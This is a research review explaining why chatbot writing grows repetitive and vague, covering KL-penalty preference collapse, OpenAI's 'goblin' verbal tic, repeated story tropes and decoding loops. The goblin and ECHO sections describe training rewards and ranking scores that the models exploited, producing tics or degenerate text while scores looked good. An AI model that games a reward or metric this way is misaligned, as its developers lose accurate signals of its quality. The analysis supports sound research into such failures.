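Longer training can have a similar effect to a smaller $\beta$. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward, and the KL penalty opposes it. The paper finds that, under idealised conditions, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly with the number of training steps. If two phrasings started equally likely and one became twice as likely as the other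 in the first thousand steps, it would be about a thousand times as likely after ten thousand.

The remedy in that paper divides the reward for each outcome by the model's current probability of producing it, so the reward shrinks as the outcome becomes more common. The model then ends up producing outcomes in proportion to their original rewards. Two phrasings that score 1.00 and 1.02 would appear about 49.5% and 50.5% of the time.

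All of this assumes that a model can take on any set of probabilities, which real networks can't. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops that assumption for the case where the reward only marks answers as valid or invalid. Ideally, tuning would remove the invalid answers and leave the valid ones in their original proportions. But among the models that training can reach, those with the fewest invalid answers tend to give only a few different answers, and a small $\beta$ favours those models. Variety could then shrink even though the reward ranks no valid answer above another. The paper's prediction is qualitative and doesn't estimate the size of the loss.

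### Whose preference the KL penalty protects

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had already argued that the KL penalty itself distorts preferences. In their opening example, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. With no penalty, the best-scoring model always gives the majority's answer. The penalty reduces this effect, but it also pulls the model towards the answers the reference model favoured.

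For two answers, let $p$ be the reference model's share for the first and $q$ the share that the rewards alone would give it. After tuning, the first answer's share is

$$\frac{p\,q}{p\,q + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

When $\beta$ is 1, $q$ is the proportion of raters who prefer the first answer. The model reproduces that proportion only if $p$ is one half.

In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked to suggest a drink and can answer coffee or tea. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 80% of the time. If raters are evenly split, the tuned model does the same. The figure rises to 86% if 60% of raters prefer coffee, and falls only to 73% if 60% prefer tea. So the penalty favours the answer most raters prefer only when the reference model already favours it. By the same reasoning, a stock phrase that was already common after supervised fine-tuning could survive preference tuning even if most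 raters mildly disliked it.

Xiao and colleagues show that the distortion remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse", the reference model gives one answer nearly all the probability and tuning leaves the minority's answer with almost none.

Xiao and colleagues looked for this case by drawing pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, an older Meta model. The reference model usually gave one answer of the pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. However, the researchers suspect that differences in length explain much of the imbalance, because the probability of an exact text falls rapidly with its length. A long answer recommending tea could be far less probable than a short one recommending coffee, even if the model had no preference between the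 drinks. The test therefore provides little evidence about competing phrases of similar length.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across many answers. In theory, the tuned model then matches the raters' preferences, so the two phrasings in the earlier example would end at 50.5% and 49.5%. The first version failed on OPT-1.3B, with a perplexity above 2,300 compared with about 7 after ordinary tuning, because without the reference model almost nothing kept the output readable. A revised version applies the bonus only to answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. It reduced the divergence between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

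Matching the split among raters is not always desirable. If 70% of raters choose the correct dose of a medicine, a chatbot should give that dose every time. The proposal makes more sense for drinks, metaphors and turns of phrase, where the minority isn't wrong.

Later papers disagree about whether another kind of penalty would help. Xiao and colleagues prove that the bias remains even if the KL divergence is replaced with any other member of a broad family of measures, the f-divergences. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes using other members of that family to preserve variety when a program checks the answers. Both could be right, because a model can keep more of its correct solutions to a problem and still fail to match the proportions in which raters prefer them. GX-Chen and colleagues find that reversing the direction of the KL divergence, which many researchers expected to preserve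 variety, can also produce a single dominant answer. They consider the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards more important.

### The goblins

The best-documented case of a reward producing a verbal tic comes from OpenAI's investigation of its own models. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why they kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

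OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Staff were already checking for verbal tics because users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to check for "goblin" too. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

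The creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and this time the staff found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times the rate in other responses. The personality's hidden instructions called for playful language and an enjoyment of the world's strangeness, which partly explains the gap, but the passage OpenAI published doesn't mention creatures.

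OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet as creature words became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them, though from a much lower starting point. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

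OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded text contains a tic. The model then produces the tic more often, and developers use some of that output for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the tic even more likely. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Further checks identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics too, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

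OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy option and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex's instructions not to mention creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

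### How much the goblin case explains

OpenAI could inspect the reward directly, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model, so its account is good evidence that the reward favoured goblins. The evidence that this reward caused the whole increase is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't report training a second model without the reward and doesn't estimate how much the reused examples added.

The account also doesn't clearly show that optimisation magnified a small preference. Creature words scored higher in 76.2% of datasets, but that figure doesn't measure how much higher. OpenAI writes that it had "unknowingly" given these metaphors "particularly high rewards". If the bonus was large, this is mainly a case of a faulty reward, and optimisation didn't need to magnify it much.

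An experiment with small open models suggests that a habit's spread to other settings needs its own explanation. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that always included the word "Goblin", each time under one set of hidden instructions. When the instructions were "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Qwen3-4B used the word in 56.0% of its answers under that instruction and in an average of 39.4% under others. When the instructions described a playful mentor, the habit was mostly confined to them, and the word's rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under those instructions than under others.

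The habit should therefore have stayed within the playful personality, but earlier training could remove that barrier. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblin answers with no special instructions, and then trained it on them again under a personality, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. This is similar to OpenAI's feedback loop, in which goblins from one round of training turned up in the examples for the next. However, the experiment taught the word through examples, while OpenAI's loop began with a reward, and a habit learned from a reward may spread differently.

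It is still unknown why a Nerdy reward would favour goblins. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the reward reflected people's ratings or a model's judgment of what sounded nerdy. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected several guesses before the company published its findings. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that a couple of raters had loved goblin imagery and that training had overemphasised their feedback. Another guess was that the model had picked up the idiom of programmers, who call strange bugs "cursed". Commenters added that fantasy creatures are an old part of programming culture, and one quoted an early Unix manual in which a gnome deep in the system collects what the user types.

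The same post also shows how easily a small test can miss a tic. Its author asked five GPT models, ten times each, what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Goblins came up in only 2 of the 50 answers, and in none of GPT-5.5's. The author took such results as evidence against an effect of human feedback, but later added a note that Alexander seemed to have been right. A model that uses a word in 2% of its answers has about an 82% chance of not using it in ten answers. Most of the test also consisted of short questions with one-word answers, which leave no room for a metaphor.

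### When the ranking improves and the writing collapses

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) report a much more extreme failure. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank four responses to a driving situation by how serious the physical consequences would be. On 600 unseen lists, the model's accuracy at picking the best response reached 0.995. But when it generated text, almost every sample degenerated into repeating the fragment "textt", to which the original model had assigned an extremely low probability.

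The models collapsed because training gave them credit for making good responses more probable than bad ones, and lowering the probability of both by the same factor leaves that comparison unchanged. Training gradually added nearly the same shift, whatever the prompt, to the numbers from which the model computes its next token. In four collapsed models, this shift lowered the average log-probability per token by between 15 and 65 for both good and bad responses, but changed the difference between them by less than 3. As the shift grew, it raised one token's score above that of every sensible alternative.

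Li and colleagues confirmed the cause by adding the shift to the original model, which then collapsed too. Random shifts of the same size did not cause a collapse. When they subtracted half of the shift's effect on a collapsed model's token scores, the share of degenerate samples fell from 100% to 0%. The same kind of training caused a collapse in 14 of 17 base models.

In this failure, as with stock phrases, a measure that compares answers can look excellent while the model's writing becomes repetitive. Across 17 training runs on general conversations, the models that ranked answers best tended to write the samples that two separate reward models scored lowest (a correlation of about −0.78). Two of the collapsed models also developed something closer to a verbal tic, cycling through forms of "collision" or "crash", words that suit the driving material.

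In most other ways the resemblance is weak. No rater had even a slight preference for "textt", so training didn't magnify a taste for it. The word also repeats in a loop within one text, while a stock phrase usually appears once in an otherwise readable answer. And the collapse required unusually strong optimisation. The training method kept widening the gap until each token of a good response was, on average, about $e^{42}$ times as probable as a token of a bad one. Standard DPO stops at a ratio of about 1.3, and it produced no collapse even with three times as much training. *ECHO* is therefore strong evidence that a model can get good ranking scores despite a serious fault, but it has little bearing on how "delve" became popular.

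### A perfect optimiser and a biased score

Those who blame the ratings reply that optimisation needs a difference to magnify. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio of probabilities, however small $\beta$ is. The scores also determine which phrase the model comes to favour. If "Note that" had scored 0.02 higher, the model would have acquired the opposite habit. Even a perfect optimiser would reproduce a bias in the scores, as Zhang and colleagues stress for typicality bias, so on this view developers should correct the ratings first.

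Scores can differ even when nobody prefers one phrasing to another, because a reward model will almost never give two equally good phrasings exactly the same score. Suppose a model has five ways to begin an answer, each with a 20% chance, and errors in the reward model give them scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the top-scoring opening would end up in about 64% of answers and the lowest in about 1%. These errors are tiny, since raters who agreed with the scores would choose the top opening over the bottom one only 51% of the time. More careful raters might not remove them.

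If chance errors in each reward model were responsible, different companies' models would have different stock phrases, and the phrases would change from one version to the next. If raters everywhere shared a bias, different companies' models would have the same phrases. Druck's counts fit the chance-error explanation fairly well, since most tells belonged to only one family of models, and two successive GPT versions shared fewer than half of their tells. The goblins fit it too. Chance errors can't easily explain why nearly all of 25 models compare time to a river or a weaver. A shared bias could, but so could the text that all of those models learned from.

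## The view that the training text is to blame

If many models compare time to a river, the reason may be that the comparison is common in their training text. Some people who blame the training text think the web is full of generic prose and that a model learns to write like an average page. Others point out that developers draw on the same sources, so their models learn the same phrases. Developers also increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, which could pass a phrase from one model to the next.

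### A web full of generic prose

Much of the web reads like the vague answer about tomato seedlings. A gardening publisher who wants visitors from every climate has good reason to write that the right approach depends on your situation, and a model trained on thousands of such pages will tend to write the same way. This explanation of vagueness is plausible, but testing it would require measuring how vague web pages on a subject are and comparing them with a model's answers on that subject.

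The explanation works less well for stock phrases. Pretraining teaches a model how likely each continuation is, rather than teaching it to blend everything it reads into an average. If a phrase follows a certain kind of opening 2% of the time in the training text, the model should also use it there roughly 2% of the time, as long as the software samples from the unaltered probabilities. If the model uses the phrase far more often than that, something else must be causing the excess.

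Many stock phrases are far more common than that. Juzek and Ward compared ChatGPT's abstracts with human text and found that "delves" is one of them. They also tested GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model, and found that "delves" had fallen from 183 to 23 uses per million words, while "underscores" had risen from 60 to 1,049. The instructions differed slightly between the two tests, but ordinary web text can't have changed that much between the two models. OpenAI's choices about data or later training are a more likely cause.

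Their work on Llama supports the same conclusion. The assistant version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors did. The base version had learned from a great deal of web text without developing these tendencies to the same degree.

### Shared sources and model-written text

*Artificial Hivemind* suggests that different companies' models may give similar answers because of "shared data pipelines across regions" or contamination from synthetic data. It says the exact causes remain unclear because companies keep the details of training secret, and it leaves a causal analysis to others.

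Different models' answers may also be less similar than the paper's best-known example suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled the metaphors about time by what each answer compared time to. These labels, like their other analyses, contradicted the description of the answers as two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. But some similarity between models remained under their stricter baseline, and that still needs an explanation.

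Language models may write alike because they learn from the same sources. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, notes that large training sets often draw on Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and that they contain too much formal English from countries such as Britain and the United States. Models that learn from the same archive would likely share its formal tone and most common metaphors, but not a phrase that is rare in it.

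Synthetic data could spread rare phrases, and it now enters training early. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German language model for phones, treats having another model rewrite web pages as standard practice. The team had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B rewrite about 84 billion tokens of web text with little educational value in the style of textbooks or blogs. Models trained only on the resulting 73 billion tokens did about as well as models trained on better original pages. This gives developers a good reason to use rewritten text, but any habit of the rewriting model will appear throughout it. If Qwen3-8B used a particular phrase once every 10,000 tokens, the rewritten text would contain it more than seven million times.

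Supervised fine-tuning on the same synthetic data can make rival models sound alike. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. This reduced a classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Dialogues written by people might have had a similar effect, so the experiment is stronger evidence that sharing examples makes models alike than that synthetic examples have a special effect.

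### How long a borrowed style lasts

Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger "teacher" model, a practice called distillation. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) looked for traces of the teacher in the order of parts of speech, such as an article followed by an adjective and a noun, rather than in the words themselves. It identified the right teacher from these patterns much more often than the 20% expected by chance, but far from reliably.

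In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a later method that does better. They count sequences of three to five parts of speech across many answers and discard those that all the candidate teachers use about equally. They then check whether the smaller model is unusually close to one candidate.

They tested 12 public models that other groups had built from two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Ten of the 12 had since been trained further without any new R1 answers. Using both mathematics and conversation prompts, they still identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, and they correctly found no sign of R1 in the two base models before distillation. When Jang and colleagues followed models through training, the teacher's sentence patterns appeared during supervised fine-tuning and stayed detectable through preference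 tuning and reinforcement learning.

All 12 models had the same teacher, and readers may not notice a pattern that a program can detect. Still, the result shows that a style learned from another model can persist through a good deal of later training. OpenAI's reuse of outputs containing "goblin" is a similar process within one company.

Training on text from several models may do less harm than training on text from one. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) found in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* that fine-tuning on synthetic data from diverse sources helped preserve the variety of a model's output.

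Distillation can carry a word such as "delve" from one model to another, but the first model must have acquired it in some other way.

### The lighthouse keeper called Elias

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, traced one set of repeated ideas back through a model's training data. They began with five versions of a bare request, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story". They sent each version 1,000 times to each of four models. One was a small reasoning version of OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open model, and the others were GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. This produced 20,000 stories totaling 12.8 million words.

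The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". In one of Gemini's stories, the lighthouse "did not guide ships; it signaled to the stars", which is also a "not X, but Y" sentence.

To find the most repeated words, Hamilton and Mimno had another model pick out the names, places and occupations in every story. They kept words that at least two of the four models had used, then used a statistical method to cut the list to the most common. The 11 words left were "Elias", "Mara", "Elara", "lighthouse", "keeper", "clockmaker", "baker", "fisherman", "librarian", "mayor" and "conductor". At least one of them appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Some of the occupations, such as baker and mayor, are ordinary in a story, but each occupation other than "keeper" appeared in less than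 7% of the stories, so the lighthouse and the names contribute most to that figure.

The models did not all favour the same names. This table gives uses per million words:

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lighthouse" | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |
| "Elias" | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| "Mara" | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| "Elara" | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |

All four models wrote about lighthouses, but Gemini, GPT and OLMo each used a different name most often, and Claude seldom used any of the three. A source shared by all the developers could explain the lighthouses, but it explains the names poorly unless each company's later training favoured a different one from the same pool.

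### Looking for Elias in the training data

OLMo is useful here because its training data is public. Hamilton and Mimno compared the 20,000 stories with 2,700 English novels from 2007 to 2021, with fiction from the web text in OLMo 3's pretraining data, and with the stories in its post-training data, which covers all the stages after pretraining. The figures are again uses per million words:

| | Models' stories | Novels | Web fiction | Post-training stories |
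|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lighthouse" | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| "Elias" | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| "Mara" | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| "Elara" | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |

Lighthouses are also rare in amateur fiction. Of 272,600 human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum, 235 mentioned one, which is less than 0.1%. The last two columns are approximate because a program sorted the fiction from the other training text, and in a test about a quarter of the passages it labelled as fiction were something else. An error of that size could not hide a gap of a hundredfold or more.

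The post-training data contained 78,958 stories, and 3,053 of them (3.9%) had at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Most of the 3,053 stories were in the fine-tuning data because it was by far the largest set.

This is strong evidence against simple copying of common text. A model that imitated its post-training stories in proportion would use one of the 11 words in about 4% of its own stories. The fairest comparison is with OLMo's output alone, since the post-training data is OLMo's. Per word of text, "lighthouse" was about 190 times as frequent in OLMo's output as in its post-training stories, and "Elara" about 60 times as frequent. The 3,053 stories make up less than one in a million of the roughly four billion documents in its training. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a powerful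 training method can give a small dataset a disproportionate effect.

The formula for preference tuning shows that this is possible. A rise from 3.9% of stories to 88.3% multiplies the odds by about 188. With $\beta$ at 0.01, that takes a score advantage of only about 0.05, which means raters choose such a story 51.3% of the time. On this account, the model learns the lighthouse from the training text, and preference tuning makes it common. The calculation assumes that the model's own share was 3.9% before preference tuning, which the study doesn't measure.

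Hamilton and Mimno's count also doesn't show that preference tuning favoured lighthouses, because it covered only the preferred answers in the DPO data. If the rejected answers contained just as many lighthouses, training on the comparison would do little to make the model write more of them. The data is open, so anyone could count the lighthouses in the rejected answers too.

OLMo may also have learned its habit from a smaller set of stories, those that answered a request with no subject. The four models were given such a request, whereas many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games or American cartoons and so presumably answered specific requests. Suppose that 2,000 of the 78,958 stories answered a request with no subject and that 88% of those contained one of the words. That would be 1,760 stories, well within the 3,053, and imitation would be enough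 to explain OLMo's habit. Hamilton and Mimno found that the lighthouse stories were concentrated among generic fiction, which fits this possibility, but they don't report how often a request with no subject led to one.

Earlier models probably wrote many of OLMo's post-training stories. One clue is the name "Elara", which is almost absent from the novels and appears in only three of the Reddit stories, but is about 90 times as common in the post-training stories as in OLMo's web fiction. If earlier models did write many of those stories, the name reached OLMo through synthetic data.

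Hamilton and Mimno suggest that all current models probably used the preference data that contains these words. But they could examine only OLMo's data, so the origin of the lighthouses in Claude's and Gemini's writing is still a guess. The study also covered only English.

They suggest that the lighthouse appears because training may favour the safest stories. The post-training data included adult content, crude humour and copyrighted characters, and a story about a lonely lighthouse keeper avoids all of these. They did not test the idea, and it does not explain why the safe choice should be a lighthouse rather than a school or a farm. One test would be to give a reward model pairs of equally harmless stories that differ only in their setting.

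### Did "delve" come from raters in Africa?

A popular theory traces "delve" to the English of the people who helped train ChatGPT. In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT. Many Nigerians objected that they had learned such words at school. Nine days after Graham's post, the journalist Alex Hern argued in *The Guardian* that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that workers in Nigeria had passed it on to the model. The blogger Willison (2024) called this "a pretty solid theory".

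Hern wrote that the workers supplied example inputs and outputs, which would make supervised fine-tuning responsible, while Willison described them voting on the best answers, which is preference tuning. Either way, the theory can be right only if Nigerians use the word unusually often, enough of them worked on ChatGPT, and their usage affected the model.

The evidence on usage is mixed. Juzek and Ward found no support for the theory in the International Corpus of English. Ugwuanyi checked a large collection of online news and found the highest rates of "delve into" in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not among the leaders. But Hern's claim is about business English, so news doesn't quite test it. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as common in Nigerian text as in American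 text. But the Nigerian figure is based on five word pairs in a sample of about 400,000 words. Each use normally belongs to two pairs, one with the word before it and one with the word after, so "delve" may have appeared only three times.

Little is publicly known about who the workers were. OpenAI surveyed the people who rated and wrote answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and reported the results in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Of the 19 who replied, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. One was Zimbabwean, and none was Nigerian or Kenyan. The survey was voluntary and covered an earlier model, so it doesn't rule out that Nigerians worked on ChatGPT, but it gives the theory no support.

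Chooi also looked for an effect on the models themselves. Between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the data company Scale AI closed its rating platform in Nigeria. Meta probably used Scale AI's workers, so Nigerians may have helped to train the first model but not the second. For each model $M$, Chooi calculated

$$\Delta(M) = d(M,\text{US}) - d(M,\text{Nigeria})$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of word-pair frequencies. If $\Delta$ is higher for the assistant version than for the base version, later training has moved the model towards Nigerian English. It rose for Llama 2 and fell for Llama 3.1. The Llama 2 assistant also avoided contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English does.

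This is the best evidence that raters' English can affect a model, but it has other possible explanations. The Nigerian sample was entirely written text, while the word pairs typical of the American sample included "do you" and "I was", which suggest conversation. A model that became more formal for any reason would therefore seem to move towards Nigerian English. Chooi replies that Llama 3.1 should then have moved the same way, but Meta may have changed its example answers between the two models.

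The counts for "delve" itself don't support the theory. The number of pairs containing the word rose from 1 in the base version of Llama 2 to 7 in the assistant version, and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1, which probably had no Nigerian raters, therefore used "delve" more. Chooi considers these numbers too small to settle the matter.

Juzek and Ward's later experiment can't settle it either. The participants, about 90% of whom were from Africa, slightly preferred the texts with more of the overused words, but there was no comparison group from elsewhere. Americans might have chosen the same texts. Showing the same 30 pairs to raters in several countries would be a cheap test. Chooi proposes a more expensive one, in which identical models get the same fine-tuning and each is then trained on ratings from a different country.

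## The view that prediction, thin requests and heavy exposure are enough

Chatbot prose might be vague and repetitive even if raters had no bias and the training text were excellent. Predicting text can favour general replies, many users include little detail in their requests, and people read so much chatbot prose that ordinary writing habits may start to annoy them.

### Why the likeliest reply is often vague

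Suppose someone asks a colleague where the stapler is, and a model has to predict the answer. One vague reply, "It should be around somewhere", has a probability of 10%. Thirty specific replies, such as "Second drawer on the left" and "Priya has it", have a probability of 3% each. Together the specific replies have a probability of 90%, but each is less likely than the vague one, so software that always chooses the most likely reply will give the vague one.

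The vague reply comes out ahead because it suits nearly every office, while each specific reply suits only a few. Pipis and colleagues prove a small result, as part of their work on loops, that produces the same numbers. Suppose the training text covers $n$ equally common situations, each with its own correct reply. Writers give a vague reply that fits them all with probability $p$, and the correct one otherwise. A model that can't tell the situations apart does best by giving the vague reply its full probability $p$ and each specific reply

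$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p$ at 10% and thirty situations, each specific reply has a probability of 3%. A model that could tell the situations apart would give the correct reply a probability of 90%, so its most likely reply would be the useful one. Prediction therefore favours vagueness mainly when the request leaves out information or the model hasn't learned to use it.

If the software samples replies in proportion to their probabilities, the vague one appears 10% of the time, as it does among people. Lowering the temperature makes it more common. If temperature applied to whole replies, the vague reply's share would be 27% at 0.5 and 93% at 0.2. Typicality bias in preference tuning would sharpen the probabilities in much the same way. Since chatbots normally sample, prediction alone can't explain why they would be vaguer than the people they learned from.

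### The systems that answered "I don't know"

Early neural dialogue systems did choose the most likely reply, and the results were much as the stapler example suggests. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Its top reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", and "Twenty-five" ranked well below it. "I don't know" occurs in 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitle data, but that reply and three other stock ones, including "Oh my god", made up 32% of the model's output.

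Their remedy was to favour replies that are likely after this particular message but unlikely in general. If $S$ is the message and $T$ a possible reply, the software chooses the reply with the highest value of

$$\log p(T\mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

The first term is the usual score. The second uses $p(T)$, the reply's probability when the message is ignored, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for generic replies. Suppose "It should be around somewhere" has a probability of 10% after the stapler question and 1% when the message is ignored, while "Second drawer on the left" has probabilities of 3% and 0.01%. With $\lambda$ at 1, replies are ranked by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 10 for the vague reply and 300 for the specific one.

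Gibberish is rare too, so this rule can reward ungrammatical replies. One version therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words. Another produced a long list of ordinary candidates and reranked them, partly by how well each reply predicted the message. On the subtitle data, the first version more than tripled the ratio of different words to total words. In a test on Twitter conversations, crowd workers slightly preferred the reranked replies, but they had been told to favour specific ones. Some of the new replies, such as "I'm the only one in the world" in answer to "I'm losing my grip", were no more useful than the old ones.

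Li and colleagues changed only how the software chose a reply, not how the model was trained. Better replies were already among the candidates, which is good evidence that the rule for choosing was part of the problem. But these models were tiny by current standards and worked from very little of the conversation, so they were worse at distinguishing situations than a modern chatbot is.

Making replies more varied doesn't necessarily make them more informative. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) points out that a system could alternate between "I haven't a clue" and "I haven't the foggiest". That would reduce the repetition without adding any information.

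### How a loop strengthens itself

Always choosing the most likely word also produces loops. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 do this, 73.66% of its passages ended by repeating a phrase at least three times, compared with 0.28% of human passages. Sampling from the unaltered probabilities reduced this to 0.22%. They found that each repetition of a phrase made a further repetition more likely. They suggested that people don't write this way because they try not to state the obvious, and doubted that training larger models in the same way would solve the problem.

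Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training objective for repetition. When their model always chose the most likely next word, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The model also favoured repetition when it was only predicting the next word of a human text. Its top guess was one of the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, while the true next word was one of them only 49% of the time. To reduce repetition, they added a training penalty for giving probability to words already used.

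*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) calls the growing probability of repetition a self-reinforcement effect, and finds that it is stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability. The effect may be a reasonable prediction from an odd context. Text that has repeated a sentence five times may well be a chant or a faulty web page, so a sixth repetition is a good guess.

An experiment by Pipis and colleagues supports this idea. They trained a small model on simulated walks through a network of points, and one example in a thousand only went back and forth. These examples had little effect at the start of a walk. But once the model had gone back and forth for a while, the probability that it would continue rose towards 1. When the training data left out those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

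Small changes in the model's confidence can greatly change how long a loop lasts. If a repeated sentence has 20 tokens and the model continues the loop with the same probability $q$ at each token, the chance of completing another copy is $q^{20}$. At $q = 0.99$, that chance is about 82%, and the loop lasts for 4 or 5 more copies on average. At $q = 0.999$, it lasts for about 49 more on average.

Chen and Wang (2026) show in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that top-p sampling, a common setting, can make it impossible for a model to leave a loop. Holtzman and colleagues introduced the method to prevent nonsense. It keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 90%. If the token that continues the loop has a probability of 90% or more, it is the only one left. Chen and Wang repeated sentences and other short passages up to 200 times in the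 context of eleven small open models. With a 90% threshold, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, had no way out of the loop during the last ten repetitions. All of the passages had a way out when the probabilities were unaltered.

A loop can also continue to the end of an answer even when escape is possible. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for structured text such as tables and lists 360 times. At a temperature of 0.6, 53 answers looped until they hit the length limit, even though the software excluded no tokens. With the developer's recommended settings, 59 did. At a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, the number fell to 24. Low temperature seems to matter more than top-p in this case. The kind of text matters too. With the recommended settings, the model looped in 21% of structured answers and in none of its ordinary prose.

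Penalties for repetition can do harm, because good writing often requires repetition. A popular penalty called DRY applies to tokens that would continue a repeated passage, and it grows with the length of the repeat. It lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Chen and Wang explain that derivations constantly reuse the same expressions.

Researchers still disagree about whether loops come mainly from repetitive training text or from the network itself. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared two families of models trained on the same public text. Each model started from random pairs of tokens and always took the most likely next token. The Pythia models got stuck on a single token in 37% to 80% of cases, compared with at most about 5% for the GPT-Neo models. Something besides the training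 text must explain this gap. But the models could see only two tokens at a time, so the results may have little bearing on real conversations.

Repetition may also have more than one mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, studied Pythia models that produced identical loops from two kinds of prompt. One was ordinary text that set off a loop, and the other already contained the repeated passage twice. The models' confidence was high from the start with the first kind, but rose only gradually with the second. The two kinds of loop also relied partly on different attention heads, the parts of a network that draw on earlier words. These are small, older models, but the result suggests that a single remedy may not stop every loop.

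### Loops in models that reason

Loops became less severe as models and their training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues think the main reason is that a small model doesn't learn its teacher's behaviour accurately. They illustrate this with a junction that has five exits, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the walker takes the correct exit 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't identify the correct exit should split the 70% evenly, giving each exit 14%, which makes going back the most likely move. Going back to the start corresponds to the vague reply in the stapler example.

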